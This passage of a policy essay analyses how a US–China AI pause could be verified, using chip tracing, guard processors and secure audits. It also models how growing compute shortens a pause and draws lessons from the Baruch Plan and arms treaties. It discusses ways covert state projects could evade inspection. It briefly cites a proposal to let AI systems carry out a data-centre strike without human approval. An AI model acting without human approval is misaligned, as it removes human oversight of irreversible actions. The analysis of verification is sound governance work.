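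Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to it, whereas chips that run a finished model to answer questions mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. At 10 megabytes a second, a group would take about 28 hours to send a full set of corrections to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, but only a fraction of a millisecond to send a page of text. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors don't have to see any code. However, researchers are developing ways to train models with much less communication, which weakens this approach.

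Sensors could also measure how much electricity the chips use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current a chip draws can confirm what its owner says the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from power use alone will be difficult when a well-resourced government is trying to disguise it.

### A guard on every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would build verification into AI hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a second processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and record the chip's work. It could count the chip's calculations, identify the training data and prove that the chip had not performed certain operations. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and might permanently disable itself.

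A country would also have to trust that its rival had not built a weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to longstanding suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the device together and justify every choice to one another. If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guard processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

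Manufacturing needs supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With 100, the chance would be less than 10 percent. A secret training run would need many compromised chips, but a thief might need only one to extract a powerful model. FlexHEGs could therefore be secure enough to enforce a limit on training but not to stop a model from leaking.

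### People who know about a covert project

A covert project needs staff, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues propose gathering evidence through whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees, and ordinary intelligence work. All three have precedents, and governments could use them with little preparation. It is hard to know how much to rely on them, because a project might employ only a few loyal people who lie well.

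A larger project is much more likely to have an employee who reports it. Suppose each employee has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 92 percent with 500 employees, but only 22 percent with 50. Real employees influence one another, and a government can choose people whose families it can threaten, so the true chances could be much lower.

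Staff also matter for enforcing a ban on research, because research may leave no trace in a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations that do risky work. The paper ranks their costs and benefits only informally, so the ranking can help governments choose which methods to test but does not show that any would work.

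### Plan A's 98.5 percent

Plan A combines most of these steps. The United States and China would trace existing chips through customer records, move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, and let each other's auditors inspect those sites. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and concludes that the United States could be confident that at least that share of China's chips was under inspection.

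That conclusion does not follow from the project's own estimate. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the *world's* AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5 percent is just above the top of that range, so it is cautious as a share of the world's computing power. But China today has only about 6 percent as much computing power as the United States. If those proportions still held, 1.4 percent of the world's computing power would be perhaps a quarter of China's.

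The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The supplement's median estimate of the hidden stock is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. This is less than 1 percent of the world total only because the scenario assumes that about 200 million H100-equivalents will exist by the start of 2029.

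If those hidden chips could work together efficiently, they would reach MIRI's training cap in about half an hour. Plan A can tolerate this because it relies on the monitored projects staying far ahead of any hidden one. Verification that is adequate for Plan A could be useless for MIRI's draft treaty, which is meant to prevent dangerous AI from existing anywhere and so requires finding nearly everything.

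Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, which a covert project could copy. The plan would limit the damage by letting progress come mainly from more computing power, which such a project couldn't get by copying.

### When inspections expose too much

Governments may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply with an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that a government must reveal enough to prove its compliance, but the same information can help a rival defeat it. Arms control is possible only when some level of inspection reassures one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of the paper's cases, inspections that could show whether the country had disarmed could also expose its weaknesses to its enemies.

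AI seems especially vulnerable to this problem. An inspector with full access to a data centre could learn the algorithms that give a company its lead, or help steal a model. A complete register of data centres would also be a list of targets for the sabotage that MAIM depends on. A follower that opened its sites might reveal that it was further behind than its rival had thought, which would weaken the follower's bargaining position.

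*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to inspect a data centre without seeing its secrets. The owner stores a record of the work and gives the inspector only a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Later, the inspector chooses part of the record at random, and the owner must enter it into a secure computer. The computer gives the inspector only an answer in a form agreed in advance, such as whether the job matches its description. Neither side has to trust any digital component the other has made, because different machines repeat the calculations and both sides can watch the hardware.

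Cryptography might eventually do the same job with less equipment. A Lawfare article explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. The designers of the secure-computer system would switch to such proofs if they became practical.

These methods protect large secrets much better than small ones. If a secure computer leaked 1,000 bits a second through a hidden channel, a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a one-page description of a new algorithm would take less than a minute. The methods also don't hide a data centre's location, although chips that report their own location might reveal only the general area.

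Methods for verifying inference are also more developed than those for verifying training. A reply in the online discussion of the secure-computer design recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until ways to verify training are ready. Verifying AI in weapons is harder still. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says detailed checks on AI in mobile weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles, as Coe and Vaynman's argument implies.

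### Why verification gets harder with delay

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At those rates, the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain, which is near the middle of that range. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold.

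The range matters a lot to inspectors. Suppose a dangerous project needs 10,000 H100s today, roughly the number in the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

| Computing power needed halves every | Project needs 1,000 chips after | Project needs 100 chips after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

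Better chips would shorten all these times, and so would AI that speeds up research. A ban on research would lengthen them if governments could enforce it.

Developers may also learn to spread a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out one large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten write that such methods could eventually use consumer graphics chips, which most proposals leave out. An agreement signed soon could focus on specialised chips, while a later one might have to cover equipment that millions of people own.

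A reasonable reply is that the most advanced AI keeps using more computing power even as older capabilities get cheaper. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might eventually need to watch only clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Watching only those clusters would work if the danger is that one country pulls far ahead of the rest, but not if the danger is a fixed capability, such as designing a biological weapon, because that will keep getting cheaper whatever the leading companies do.

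### Whether the tools can be ready

Alexander reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to the Oxford report, governments that made a serious effort could verify rules for data centres within a few years, including the time to build and install the equipment. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research. In 2024 they estimated that developers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described FlexHEGs as a proposal in April 2026. These estimates count the time from when somebody funds the work, and so far few have.

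Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is right, a two-year programme would have to start by the end of 2026 to finish in time, which would leave no time to install the devices or let experts try to defeat them. Brundage's forecast for 2027 would leave even less time. On Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30 years, governments could wait a decade and still be ready. But waiting could leave them with no way to check an agreement that both sides want, whereas preparing too early would waste a modest amount of money.

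If the tools aren't ready, giving inspectors more access can partly make up for it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and network-based methods until much more research is done, but human inspectors can already count machines and confirm that they are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because it is simple to cut the power to a data centre from one place. Governments could therefore verify a crude halt at known sites much sooner than a rule that allowed inference and limited training. But a complete shutdown would deprive people of AI services they already use, so governments would probably agree to it only in an emergency.

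Baker's nuclear study recommended that governments develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and that they set up a partial system early, with the authority to fill its gaps quickly once there was political support. The United States and China could each test such a system in a few data centres that run ordinary commercial work. Engineers would then find the faults in their devices before either country's security depended on the devices.

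## How growing computing power shortens the life of a pause

The faster a cheating country could advance, the less time inspectors have to catch a breach. That speed rises during a pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how quickly the time runs out and when monitoring starts to cost more than a pause is worth.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

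In Gan's base case, a leader six months ahead can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, because copying slows as the gap closes.

Suppose the leader is 60 units ahead and both countries advance by 10 units a month, so the lead is six months. The follower gets 2 of its 10 units from its own research and 8 from copying. If the leader halts, the follower can't keep up that pace. Once the gap has shrunk to 30 units, copying adds only 4 a month, and near the end the follower has little except its own 2. The formula for catch-up time is

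ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. In this example δ is 8/60 and u is 4, so catching up takes about 12 months.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI improves. In it, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, which follows mainly from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project's post *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the lead at four to eight months. In the simple formula, copying would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

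The leader could use its 12-month lead to pause without any agreement. In the simulation, pausing for those 12 months to do safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent but uses up the lead. A badly designed slowdown, however, increases the risk. When Gan tests a cap on the leader's monthly risk, the total risk rises to 97 percent, because the cap slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and build dangerous systems of its own.

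A mutual pause can last longer, and a 24-month one would cut the risk to 7 percent. That figure assumes that the first country to reach the top of the capability scale somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the risk would be 79 percent.

### The same gap, but less time

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Both countries could therefore do research twice as fast after a year of pausing, although neither is supposed to use that speed to build better AI.

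In the example with 60 units, a follower that began cheating after a year would gain 4 units a month from its own research instead of 2, and would catch up in about 8.2 months. If it began after two years, it would gain 8 units a month and catch up in about 5.2 months. Gan's full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. These times don't halve every year because more chips speed up the follower's own research but not its copying.

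The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If inspectors promise to detect any breach within ten months, that is fast enough on the first day of the agreement. But if the follower starts cheating at month 12, it overtakes the leader more than a month before the inspectors report the breach. Just before the breach, the gap between the two countries' best models would still be the same as on the day they signed.

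### What deterrence costs

Gan then considers when both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the countries expect to divide equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country therefore gets:

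- 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause
- 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond
- 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race
- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, the victim of a breach may find out in time to restart, which leaves both countries with 1.0. If the chance of that is q, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2q. Cheating stops being worthwhile when q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

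If inspectors watching a cheat find evidence at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, their chance of finding any within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32 percent, m × w has to be 0.383, which is the model's measure of how tempting a breakout is. The required rate of findings is therefore that measure divided by the length of the window. With a 12-month window, it is 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

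Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. Gan assumes that one finding a month would cost each country 27, so they can afford at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's window falls below this at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of pausing after monitoring costs |
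|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

How long a pause can last therefore depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and a planned 36-month pause could hold until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which they don't have even on the first day, so the pause would never start.

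A slow response also shortens the time a pause can last. If the leader takes one month to restart after a warning, the last date at which the pause can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two months, that date moves to month 10.9. A government that wants a pause to last therefore has to keep its laboratories ready to restart quickly.

This security is also fairly weak. Inspectors who catch 32 percent of breaches make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Keeping that success rate to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for. A government that believed, as MIRI does, that one successful breakout could kill everyone would want at least that much monitoring, and it might be willing to pay for it because it would also value the pause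 more highly.

### Rivals with similar resources

The more a follower relies on its own research, the less time the leader has before the follower catches up. A pause can start only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, so no pause can start. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could start, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

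The more computing power the leader has relative to the follower, the shorter the lead it needs for a pause to start. If the follower copies nothing, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead when the two have equal computing power, 7.3 months ahead when the follower has half as much, and 4.9 months ahead when it has a quarter as much.

China may be a stronger follower than the one in the base case, whose own research runs only at the speed that 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. 80,000 Hours estimates that China has about 6 percent as much computing power as the United States. If research speed depends on computing power as the model assumes, Chinese research would run at about 25 percent of the American pace, compared with 13 percent in the base case. In the closest case that Gan reports, at 27 percent, the window starts at 9.1 months and the pause can hold only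 until month 8. Total chips are a crude guide to research speed, but on this evidence month 18.9 looks optimistic.

If two countries are level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead, so how long a pause can last depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes a year of full-speed progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4. If six months is enough, the pause can't start. Anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a few months could be decisive should therefore doubt that inspectors could protect a pause between equals, though someone who agrees with Fearon can be more hopeful.

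### Unequal stakes and shared safety research

The base case assumes that each country would win half of the control in a race. The pause can hold until month 10.8 if the leader would win 55 percent, but only until month 2.9 if the leader would win 60 percent. At 60 percent, the follower gets 2.14 from pausing and 0.76 from racing, so it gains 1.38 from the pause instead of 1.5. A successful breakout would still give it all the control and a payoff of 3.2. The follower is therefore more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, and the window needed rises from 6.89 to 11.15 months.

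Shared safety research can lengthen a pause. In one version, both countries promise to do as much safety research as the leader and let inspectors check it. In the simulation, this cuts the risk during a three-year pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the payoffs raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less attractive and monitoring more worthwhile, so the pause can hold until month 25.5. The benefit would disappear if checking the research raised monitoring costs by more than 27 percent. The research would also be hard to check because, as the AI Futures Project points out, most research will probably improve both safety and capability.

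### How a pause can start too early

The threat to restart has to be believable, and it may not be if AI is very dangerous. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, but the risk in the simulation is 80 percent. At that risk, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and waiting can't be worse than that, so the victim of a breach would let its rival go ahead, and the rival would know it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4.

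*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, raises a similar doubt about Plan A's threat to destroy data centres. A government that carried out the threat would lose its own data centres too, while its rival might already have copied its best models and algorithms elsewhere. The essay suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies.

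Lower risk also shortens the pause, but for a different reason. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the victim of a breach would readily restart development, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the pause lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 5.3. At the original monitoring cost, the pause therefore lasts at most a few months with the simulation's risks, whether high or low. It lasts longer in the base case because the danger there is large enough to make the pause valuable but small enough to keep retaliation worthwhile.

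### Which results depend on the assumptions

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint by a single author, Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation. The values it assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, and Gan warns against treating its dates as estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The model covers one review at a time, although countries that expected to renew a pause repeatedly might be more reluctant to cheat. It also leaves out false alarms and includes only the financial cost of inspections. If inspections exposed secrets, as Coe and Vaynman fear, governments would agree to fewer of them.

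The most questionable assumption is that a follower wins by passing the frozen leader. In the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The breakout would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack. The leader could cheat too, and the base case assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond at every date. If that window also shrinks, and a year of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to win, the last date falls to month 12.4.

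The growth of computing power affects how long the pause could hold much more than the speed of AI progress does. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the pause could hold only until month 10.9. Doubling the time that AI takes to climb the whole scale, from 18 to 36 months, moves the last date the pause could hold only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

Recent growth has been somewhat slower than the model assumes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, a doubling about every seven and a half months. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, which matches Gan's assumption, but one fast-growing company's growth is a poor guide to growth across a whole country.

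An agreement could also slow the growth of computing power. Forethought quotes Plan A's estimate that the world's total would grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, doubling every one to three years. At the middle rate of 0.2, doubling takes 18 months, three times as long as in Gan's model. As a rough adjustment, month 18.9 would become month 57, close to the end of Plan A's planned five-year pause. But much of this extra time could be lost, because Plan A would also make the two countries more alike by publishing algorithms and giving China 20 percent of the world's computing power in 2040, against 35 percent for the United States.

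Forethought doesn't use Gan's model but agrees on the direction of the effect. It calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" because they would speed up any race that followed. It expects computing power under Plan A to grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, and uses the plan's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled acceleration about five times faster. On these figures, if the agreement collapsed in 2040, the acceleration would be about 600 times faster than without the extra chips. A cheat could also use algorithms that companies had published but the agreement had banned, which Gan's model doesn't include.

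The obvious remedy is to stop making AI chips during a pause, which in Gan's model would keep the window at its original length. Forethought leans towards stopping chip production while letting algorithms slowly improve, partly because governments could allow more chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy existing data centres and factories. It admits that better algorithms are more likely than chips to leak to covert projects, and that adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable. Halting production would also be expensive for chip designers and manufacturers, which would add to the political opposition to a pause.

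### Signing at parity or with a lead

A breakout that starts later in a pause needs less time, as long as the cheating country can do its own research and more chips make that research faster. This holds whatever the exact dates, which depend on numbers that nobody knows. The shorter breakout time is a problem for long agreements. The five-year training cap that Finke proposes would last more than three times as long as the pause in the base case. Finke also proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, on the assumption that a challenger would first have to build a data centre, but a member that had kept its chips running for other purposes would already have one.

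Countries that sign at parity benefit from having equal stakes. When they have equal windows in which to respond, dividing control evenly requires the least response time. But those windows are short, so cheap and well-tested monitoring would have to be ready on the agreement's first day. The case for signing early is strongest if governments start preparing the inspections well before they sign.

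A lead gives inspectors more time, which supports McGuire's case, but widening it may add less time than he would hope. In Gan's simulations, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time by 1.5 months, and halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. But if the wider lead also convinced both countries that the leader would win 60 percent of the control instead of half, they would need a window 4.3 months longer. The model doesn't show whether a wider lead would have that effect, but it seems likely, since McGuire wants China to believe that it is losing.

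A leader could reduce this problem by offering the follower better terms than it would get from a race. Gan assumes the same division of control in a pause as in a race, but the formulas also allow the two to differ. If the leader would win 60 percent in a race but agreed to an equal division under the treaty, the pause could hold until about month 17 instead of month 2.9, provided the follower had 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. The leader would still gain 1.26 from the pause, so it would have a reason to make the offer. However, the follower would have to believe that the leader would honour the equal division after the pause.

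## What the American nuclear monopoly and later arms treaties show about timing

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It offered to give them up under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected its terms. This is the closest case to a country negotiating limits on a powerful technology after getting well ahead, although the United States was never dominant. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine the period for lessons about AI. They warn that it is a single case, and that one large shock could have produced a different outcome.

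### The American plan

In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy, and the State Department asked a group of consultants what the United States should propose to it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb, drafted most of their answer, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946.

The consultants thought inspections alone would fail, because most of the steps towards nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. No country could have such a plant, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was meant for power or for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

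The plan would have given warning of cheating but could not have prevented it. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports the consultants' estimate that a country that seized the plants on its territory would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could go to war in the meantime. The consultants also put too much hope in "denaturing", a way of treating nuclear fuel so that it would work in a power station but not in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that it was impractical.

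President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made the plan tougher. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. He thought there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared secretly.

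The order of the steps mattered even more. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. But the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium and thorium resources near the start, because surveying the world's supply would be one of the authority's first tasks. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what it wanted to know and then abandon the process after giving up very little. They count the survey among Baruch's changes, but Wu shows that the consultants had also put it first and had left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

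### The Soviet reply and the deadlock

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had nuclear weapons, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

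Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the order of steps in Baruch's plan was just as unreasonable from the Soviet side. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, Washington's ignorance of how far Soviet scientists had got and of how much uranium they had. The plan asked Moscow to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. Whichever country moved first would have had to rely on the other's goodwill, which is a simple case of the commitment problem.

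The delegates spent much of their time on the veto, although it hardly mattered. Wallace and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic" from the first day. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

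The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. In November, Stalin agreed to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center and based on Stalin's papers. Holloway doubts that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly.

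In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. In 1947 Soviet negotiators accepted periodic inspections of declared sites but not permanent inspectors, and they offered almost nothing on hidden sites. They also suggested that the control body could make some decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans should have explored this offer. The talks continued without progress until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

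### What the monopoly was worth

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first expected the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position with Moscow. He turned towards international control late in 1945, after finding that the bomb wasn't helping. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from extending its control over eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

One reason is that the United States relied on the bomb too much to trade it away. It had demobilised most of its wartime army, while the Soviet Union still had about 175 divisions. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, explains that because Washington saw those divisions as a threat to Europe, it would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. A country can bargain with an advantage only if it can manage without it. If the United States came to rely on superior AI to offset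 China's larger industry, it might be equally reluctant to accept limits on that AI.

The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. At the start of 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, while one of its war plans assumed 196. The country had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Secrecy kept the true number even from most policymakers, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned it in 1947.

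Some Americans wanted to use the bomb to compel agreement. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear sites. Several generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten one. Bargaining theory would predict roughly this behaviour when a country's advantage is about to disappear.

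Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. American planners did not know where the Soviet facilities were, and they had few bombs. They expected the Soviet army to occupy much of Europe for at least a year, in a war that would kill millions. The American public was tired of war, and some officials thought a surprise attack was contrary to American principles.

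Another reason was overconfidence. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. But in 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth. In September 1945, about 70 percent of the public did not want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90 percent thought other countries would soon build one.

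The same overconfidence made an agreement seem less urgent. A government that expects to stay ahead for ten years will think it has time to hold out for better terms, and will regret waiting if its lead lasts only four. McGuire's plan carries this risk because the leader has to judge when its lead is at its peak, and its estimate is likely to be too late.

McGuire could reply that the case supports him, since he thinks a follower negotiates seriously only when it has lost hope of catching up. Stalin never lost hope, and historians think he expected to match the American bomb or offset it with a larger army. But the American lead was about four years, twice the longest lead McGuire hopes to obtain over China, and it made Stalin hurry. A shorter lead seems unlikely to discourage Beijing more, unless chips turn out to be much harder to make than bombs were.

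### Whether an offer before Hiroshima would have worked

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted negotiations to start before anybody had a bomb. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. He warned that there would otherwise be an arms race after the war. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that he might be a security risk. Churchill said that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September, Bush and Conant recommended sharing scientific information with all countries and had little more success.

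An offer in 1944 would have had advantages. The United States had no bombs to give up, so the dispute over who should disarm first would have been easier to avoid. Stalin had not yet begun his crash programme. Nobody knew for certain that the bomb would work, so both governments would have been somewhat uncertain about who would benefit from an agreement. And because Soviet spies had already penetrated the project, telling Moscow that it existed would have given away less than Churchill feared.

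But Bohr did not explain how control would work, including how to verify it or what to do with existing facilities. The United States would hardly have halted the project in the middle of a war in which it had feared Germany might build a bomb first. Any limits would therefore have begun after the war, with the United States already ahead. Stalin also firmly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and there is no obvious reason he would have been more open to them in 1944.

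Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as less conflict over Europe and Asia, leaders who worried far more about an arms race, or parity in both nuclear and conventional forces. Parity would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Forty years later, Gromyko believed that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, because Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

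Bohr's approach would therefore probably have failed too, though little would have been lost by trying it. The example supports starting talks early more than it supports expecting them to succeed.

### Later agreements and the balance of power

The agreements that countries did sign came at many different balances of power.

| Agreement | Balance when signed | What it limited | What happened later |
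|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States level, Japan behind | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Nobody had much military use for Antarctica | Military bases and weapons tests there | Still in force |
| Hotline Agreement, 1963 | United States well ahead in warheads | Nothing, since it only set up a communications link | Still in use |
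| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States well ahead in warheads | Nuclear tests everywhere except underground | Underground tests continued for decades |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Both superpowers had rockets, but neither kept bombs in orbit | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit and bases on the Moon | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear powers, while almost everyone else had no bomb | The spread of nuclear weapons | Most countries complied, but nine now have the bomb |
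| SALT I, 1972 | Near parity | Numbers of missile launchers | Both sides added more warheads to each missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Near parity | Defences against missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |

The Washington treaty is the best precedent for a bargain in which the stronger side gives up a lead it could have had. The United States was building what might have become the world's largest navy, and it opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large warships, many of them unfinished. Britain and the United States agreed to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, or 60 percent of that. Japan had wanted 70 percent, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' instructions and knew it would settle for less. In return for Japan accepting the lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on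 many of their islands in the western Pacific.

Congress was reluctant to pay for the full American fleet, so the United States gave up less than it seemed to. Still, Japan agreed in writing to a smaller fleet and kept to the main limits for over a decade. It left when nationalists at home came to see the ratio as a humiliation. A similar ratio for computing power might last about as long, which would be enough for someone who wanted a ten-year pause but not for someone who wanted a permanent one.

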